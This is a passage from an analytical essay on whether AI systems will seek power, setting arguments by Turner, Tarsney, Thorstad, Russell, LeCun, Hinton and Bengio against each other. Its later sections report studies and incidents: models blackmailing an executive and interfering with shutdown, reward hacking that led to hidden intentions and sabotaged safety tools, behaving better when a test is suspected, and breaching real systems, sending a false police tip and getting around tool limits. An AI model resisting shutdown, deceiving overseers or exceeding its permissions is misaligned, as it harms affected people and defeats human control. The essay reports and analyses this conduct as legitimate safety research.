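Turner later came to doubt a different part of the theory. In May 2023 he added a note to his blog post about the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, saying that its narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment". The post treats a reward function as a description of what the agent wants. Turner now thinks that reward in training mostly strengthens whatever computations led up to it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin might come to care about tidy rooms, or about bins, without caring about reward. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued against Turner that many training methods do produce systems that pursue reward.

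LeCun had made a similar point to Russell in 2019. He said that existing systems were trained in advance to optimise an objective and then carried out their task without regard to that objective, so they could not depart from the behaviour they had learned. If he was right, we can't work out what a trained coffee robot will do just by calculating which policy earns the most reward.

This weakens the inference from reward to behaviour, but not the one from goals to behaviour. If a system ends up caring about tidy rooms and can plan ahead, being switched off will still interfere with its goal. Turner himself reasoned this way when he argued that such a system would avoid changes to its goals that would leave less rubbish in the bin. In 2022 he had also tried to extend the theory beyond optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*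 considers a range of decision-makers, including ones that choose at random and ones that learn from experience. Its argument depends on whether a decision-maker is retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can direct it towards different outcomes.

### Predicting an agent with unknown goals

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, leaves out rewards and asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its final goals. His agent makes a series of choices that end in one of several outcomes, and it picks whatever gives the best result on average by its own values. Tarsney assumes these values are random, in the sense that no outcome is favoured in advance, no set of values is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent to everything.

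For Tarsney, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one choice leaves open everything that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to take it. If the choice expands what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to take it and may even run some risk to do so. Survival usually counts as gaining power in this sense, because an agent that stays in operation can either act or do nothing, as a destroyed agent would.

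Few real choices are so one-sided, however, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of choices and still predict what random agents will tend to do. His proof uses an example that can be illustrated with four outcomes. One choice, a veto, lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other, a boost, lets the agent raise one outcome's chance to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the veto, which guarantees it a good result, while the boost gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Neither choice simply confers more power, so we need to know something about an agent's goals to predict which one it will take.

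Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may be of limited use for prediction. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can get whatever it likes best, so no other position could be better for it. Most agents would have reason to seek such power unless their prospects were already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to pursue it. The thesis is much less useful for predicting behavior in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out a quiet life. Zador's point about retaliation therefore applies well to a machine among equals but poorly to one that could overpower everybody.

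Gaining power does not always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion. Each has absolute power over the toppings without taking any from the others. He thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way, but he leaves open exactly when seeking it would lead an agent to disempower others.

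### From useful to pursued

In his June 2026 paper, Thorstad argues that the usual statement of instrumental convergence moves too quickly between two claims. The first, which he calls Goal Realization, is that certain things, such as power, would make an agent's goals more likely to be realised, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

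Even if Goal Pursuit is true, it isn't enough to justify the fear of a takeover. Most people pursue some money and influence, but very few try to rule the world. Thorstad says the fear depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power. He denies that existing arguments establish this. Showing that AI systems will be misaligned would not establish it either, since a system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless.

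Thorstad makes three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. He says the theorems address shutdown, and resisting shutdown falls far short of seizing control of humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who points out that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

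He also objects to counting options. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, the theorems imply that most goals favour going there, which would give engineers an easy way to make machines harmless. More plausibly, a clever agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and treat them as one. But then counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do, and the argument that most goals favour avoiding shutdown relies on it.

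Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about actual agents by shuffling their goals. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but this does not show that he could easily have been one. Similarly, the goals of an AI trained with reasonable care are not drawn at random from all possible goals.

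The last two objections seriously weaken any claim about what most possible machines would do. They weaken Russell's coffee robot example less, because it doesn't depend on what most possible goals would lead a machine to do. Russell described a robot with one goal and an off switch, and worked out its best plan. Resisting shutdown is not the same as taking over, but it would contradict the claim in "Don't Fear the Terminator" that robots "will remain under our command".

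Thorstad's bank example also changes what the reassurance depends on. He could use the money, but he leaves the bank alone because he cares more about other things. The coffee robot presses the button because coffee is its only goal. Zador and LeCun's essay argues that machines are safe because they lack a drive to dominate, which they won't have unless people build it in. If Thorstad is right about why most people don't rob banks, a capable machine's safety would depend on someone giving it a concern for people strong enough to outweigh what it could gain by overpowering them.

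## Whether designers can leave the drive out

In 2019, LeCun responded to Russell's coffee robot by arguing that designers would obviously give a powerful machine reasons to leave people alone. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he compares the robot to a car without brakes, which would kill people but which nobody would be stupid enough to build.

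LeCun suggested several precautions. Designers would start with safeguard terms in the machine's objective and add more whenever it misbehaved in a way they had not foreseen, much as societies pass new laws. Part of the objective would be trainable, so that handlers could teach the machine to behave without rewriting its code. If all this failed, people could build a second machine solely to neutralise the first. LeCun expected the second machine to win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

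### Safeguards and the harms they miss

A safeguard term works only against the harms it covers. Suppose the coffee robot loses 10 points for disabling the person. Pressing the button then scores 1 − 10 = −9, and leaving the person alone still scores 0.99. If the robot can also lock the kitchen door so that nobody reaches its off switch, and the designers did not think to penalise that, locking the door scores 1 and is the best plan.

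Richard Mallah, another participant in the debate, said there were too many such caveats to write each one into an objective. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a similar problem from July 2026. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out sending forms. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model sent the police an invented tip. The rules were written instructions rather than terms in an objective, but they were incomplete in the same way.

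LeCun expected gaps and relied on people to close them. He pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that this supported his own argument. Facebook had stopped, he said, because clicks were the wrong objective, and it had put that objective into a system that was "super-powerful", if not super-smart, because it reached billions of people for hours every day. LeCun found this unremarkable because, in his view, people correct bad side effects when they appear.

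The Facebook case supports both sides. Capable engineers gave the news feed the wrong objective, maximising clicks, and then replaced it. But the feed didn't plan ahead, so it did nothing to stop them. A machine that can plan has a reason to resist such a change, because it would do less to achieve its current objective if it were given a different one. Bengio added that smarter agents can exploit a flawed objective more easily and do more damage, which leaves people less time to react.

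Machines built to police other machines would need good objectives too. LeCun suggested that people could build powerful AI systems to set the objectives of other systems. He compared this to a pair of neural networks in which one produces, for example, pictures and the other judges whether they look real. Bengio answered that learned judges tend to be biased. If the judge stays fixed while the other network trains against it, that network ends up producing one kind of picture over and over.

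Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, took a middle position. Rossi agreed with LeCun that it would be odd to give a coffee robot the ability to kill people but not the priorities to understand that coffee is not worth a life. But giving it those priorities requires value alignment, which Rossi called "still a research challenge" but thought more tractable than Russell did. Zador agreed that value alignment was important and unsolved.

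Bengio concluded that the dispute was ultimately about whether people could solve value alignment, and how sure of it they needed to be. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were perhaps satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell would not take the remaining risk with humanity's existence. The total risk depends on what the 99.9 per cent applies to. If every new powerful system carried an independent 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster among a thousand systems would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Bengio has since become less tolerant of risk. In 2026 he told Wiblin that even a 1 per cent chance of something going "really, really bad" was unacceptable.

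### Building in submission

LeCun has since developed his precautions into a proposed design, which he calls objective-driven AI. His lecture slides, LeCun (2024), call for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", which is the extra training that developers use to adjust a model's behaviour. At the centre of the design is a world model, which predicts what state the world will be in after a given action. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, he explains that a system with a world model can start from a desired state and search for a sequence of actions that leads to it. With guardrails added, the search looks roughly like this:

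choose a to minimise C(s′), subject to G₁(s′) ≤ 0, …, Gₙ(s′) ≤ 0, where s′ = M(s, a)

Here s is the current state of the world, a is a possible plan, M is the world model and s′ is the state it predicts. C measures how far s′ falls short of the goal, and each G is above zero when the plan would break one of the guardrails.

This design is attractive because the system checks its guardrails every time it acts, whereas a chatbot depends on habits learned in training. But LeCun's 2019 point that trained systems cannot depart from what they have learned would not apply to objective-driven AI, which, like the coffee robot, would work out new ways of reaching its objective as it went along. Russell's calculation therefore fits LeCun's own design better than it fitted the systems of 2019, and the design's safety depends on the guardrails.

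Some of LeCun's example guardrails would be much harder to build than others. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, they include "Don't run people over" and a rule against swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. A robot could check such rules with cameras and a decent model of its own arm. LeCun also includes subservience to humans and empathy, and nobody has a formula for either. Designers would presumably have to train a system to recognise them from examples, and it might learn something slightly different from what they meant.

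LeCun often compares future AI to a brilliant staff. In tweets quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, he wrote that political, business and military leaders often have advisers smarter than themselves, so he saw no reason for people to feel threatened by leading smarter machines. AI assistants would "simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". He told Manyika that AI systems would work like diligent research assistants, and that "we will still be their boss".

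"Don't Fear the Terminator" argued in 2019 against fearing AI, partly on the grounds that nobody would install a drive to dominate. LeCun's proposal to hardwire a drive to submit goes further, because designers must add that drive and get it right. Critics have replied that nobody knows how to build the obedient genius LeCun describes, and that dictators often start out as somebody's subordinate. The comparison with human staff is also less reassuring than it sounds, because advisers obey for reasons that have little to do with hardwiring. They want their salaries, they fear the law, and one adviser could rarely overpower everybody else.

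Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, thinks trying to keep AI submissive will fail. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he predicted that smart AI systems would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He therefore wants developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct. He said a mother and her baby were the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one.

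LeCun called Hinton's proposal to give machines a maternal instinct a simplified version of what he had been proposing for years. Both think designers must build a motive in, and both take their models from evolution, which had supplied the drives that Zador and LeCun were glad machines lacked. But care and obedience can conflict, since a good mother won't let her baby play with a knife however loudly it cries. Hinton's proposal has the advantage that a caring machine would have a reason to stay caring, while a machine that obeyed only because of a guardrail would have no such reason to keep obeying. Hinton said most caring machines would not want to lose the maternal instinct, because they would not want people to die.

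### Bengio's systems without goals

Bengio drew the opposite lesson from the same worry and tried to remove the goals. He has compared his proposal, Scientist AI, to the laws of physics, which can be used to predict outcomes but have no preference among them, according to the summary of his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025). He presented the idea at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. According to Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he argued that instructing AI systems to be helpful and harmless isn't enough, because in laboratory experiments advanced systems had already resisted shutdown and lied to achieve their objectives.

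LeCun spoke at the same event and then posted a rebuttal, which the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that no system can do anything useful without an objective, and that AI should be built so that it can only fulfil the goals people give it, within its guardrails. He agreed with Bengio that language models are "intrinsically unsafe", in his view because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text.

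That concession is hard to reconcile with what LeCun said in India the same month, that machines will want domination only "if we hardwire it into them", since a model that emulates people could copy their ambition too. LeCun can answer that he would not build AI that way, but then his reassurance covers only the machines he hopes to build. It does not cover the models that emulate people, which hundreds of millions of people are using.

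LeCun and Bengio are closer than the exchange suggests. In April 2026 Bengio told Wiblin that he had extended his design to agents, which would choose actions using a predictor's estimates of how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal and also meet a safety goal. LeCun's planner also searches for actions that reach a goal within safety limits. They differ mainly in how the machine would judge safety. LeCun wants designers to specify the guardrails, whereas Bengio wants an honest predictor to estimate the chance of harm, including harms that nobody listed. Bengio says the mathematics supports this if developers train the system in certain ways. His non-profit has yet to show that the approach works at the scale of leading models.

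### How trained systems have behaved

The evolutionary argument often skips instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for most goals. One can accept that idea and still make a stronger version of the argument, which needs neither design. Evolution often rewarded power-seeking and involved no attempt to prevent it, but developers can try to prevent it, and training a system not to seek power may not be very hard. This argument deserves weight because training discourages whatever bad behaviour the trainers notice. They may miss some, though, and tests of existing models give some idea of how serious that problem is.

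Anthropic ran the best-known test in 2025. Its researchers put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Anthropic later wrote that the models had taken harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder.

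The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a model would do this at work. They also don't establish why it happened. A model might have reasoned that it could not pursue its goals once it was off, as instrumental convergence predicts. Or it might have recognised a familiar plot and acted as the AI in such stories does. Anthropic now favours something like the second explanation. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and said it had fully removed the behaviour from newer models.

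If so, Zador and LeCun were partly right, since the bad behavior came from human fears and developers could train it out. But no developer had put it in, and removing it in one kind of test doesn't remove it in all of them. In its later case studies, Anthropic describes models altering records, hiding a code change and protecting another model against a user's instructions.

Palisade Research, a non-profit, tested shutdown more directly in 2025. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when told to allow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind then reworded the instructions to make clear that shutting down took priority over the problems, and the resistance disappeared. They attributed the resistance to unclear instructions rather than a drive to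 survive. Palisade later reported that some models, including xAI's Grok 4, sometimes still interfered even when explicitly told not to.

The DeepMind explanation is probably right about o3, and it counts against a survival instinct. It counts much less against Russell's argument, because his robot has no survival instinct either. The model had a task, a shutdown would have kept it from finishing, and nobody had made clear whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown mattered more.

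Training can also produce bad behaviour by accident. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experiment Anthropic published in November 2025 on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. A model trained on real coding exercises later hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do any of these things. Bengio, quoted by the World Economic Forum (2026), compares such training to raising a baby tiger, where people choose the cub's experiences without knowing what kind of adult it will become.

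The 2026 incidents happened outside the laboratory, though most began as tests. In July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity trials. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the trials connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. These breaches are poor evidence for a machine that wants power, because Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access.

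That excuse doesn't apply to everything in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. Besides the false police tip, Claude had run commands on outside servers, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on one of its own tools. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the July incidents. None of this looks like a bid for power, but Claude does seem to have treated restrictions as obstacles to finishing its tasks, which is the habit that worries Russell, on a very small scale.

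Good test results are hard to interpret because a model may behave better when a situation looks like a test. Willison quotes a passage from Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5 in which the company declined to give full results for a set of extreme scenarios because the model's responses so often included remarks that the scenarios looked like tests. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's statement that its newer models no longer resort to blackmail.

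### "Exactly what they've been asked to do"

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Speaking to Forlini about this and the other 2026 incidents, LeCun said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He said they should have been in sandboxes, environments meant to isolate a system, but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents totally preventable and said many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity.

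Russell could accept nearly all of this. His coffee robot also does exactly what someone asked, and its designers could have prevented the harm by asking for something better. LeCun takes the agents' obedience as a sign that nothing is wrong with their motives, but Russell's whole concern is a machine that does what people ask and ignores what they forgot to mention.

LeCun's explanation is harder to reconcile with his own 2019 argument, which relied on engineers being too sensible to build a powerful machine without safeguards. By his account, some of the world's leading AI companies have now built in safeguards that don't work.
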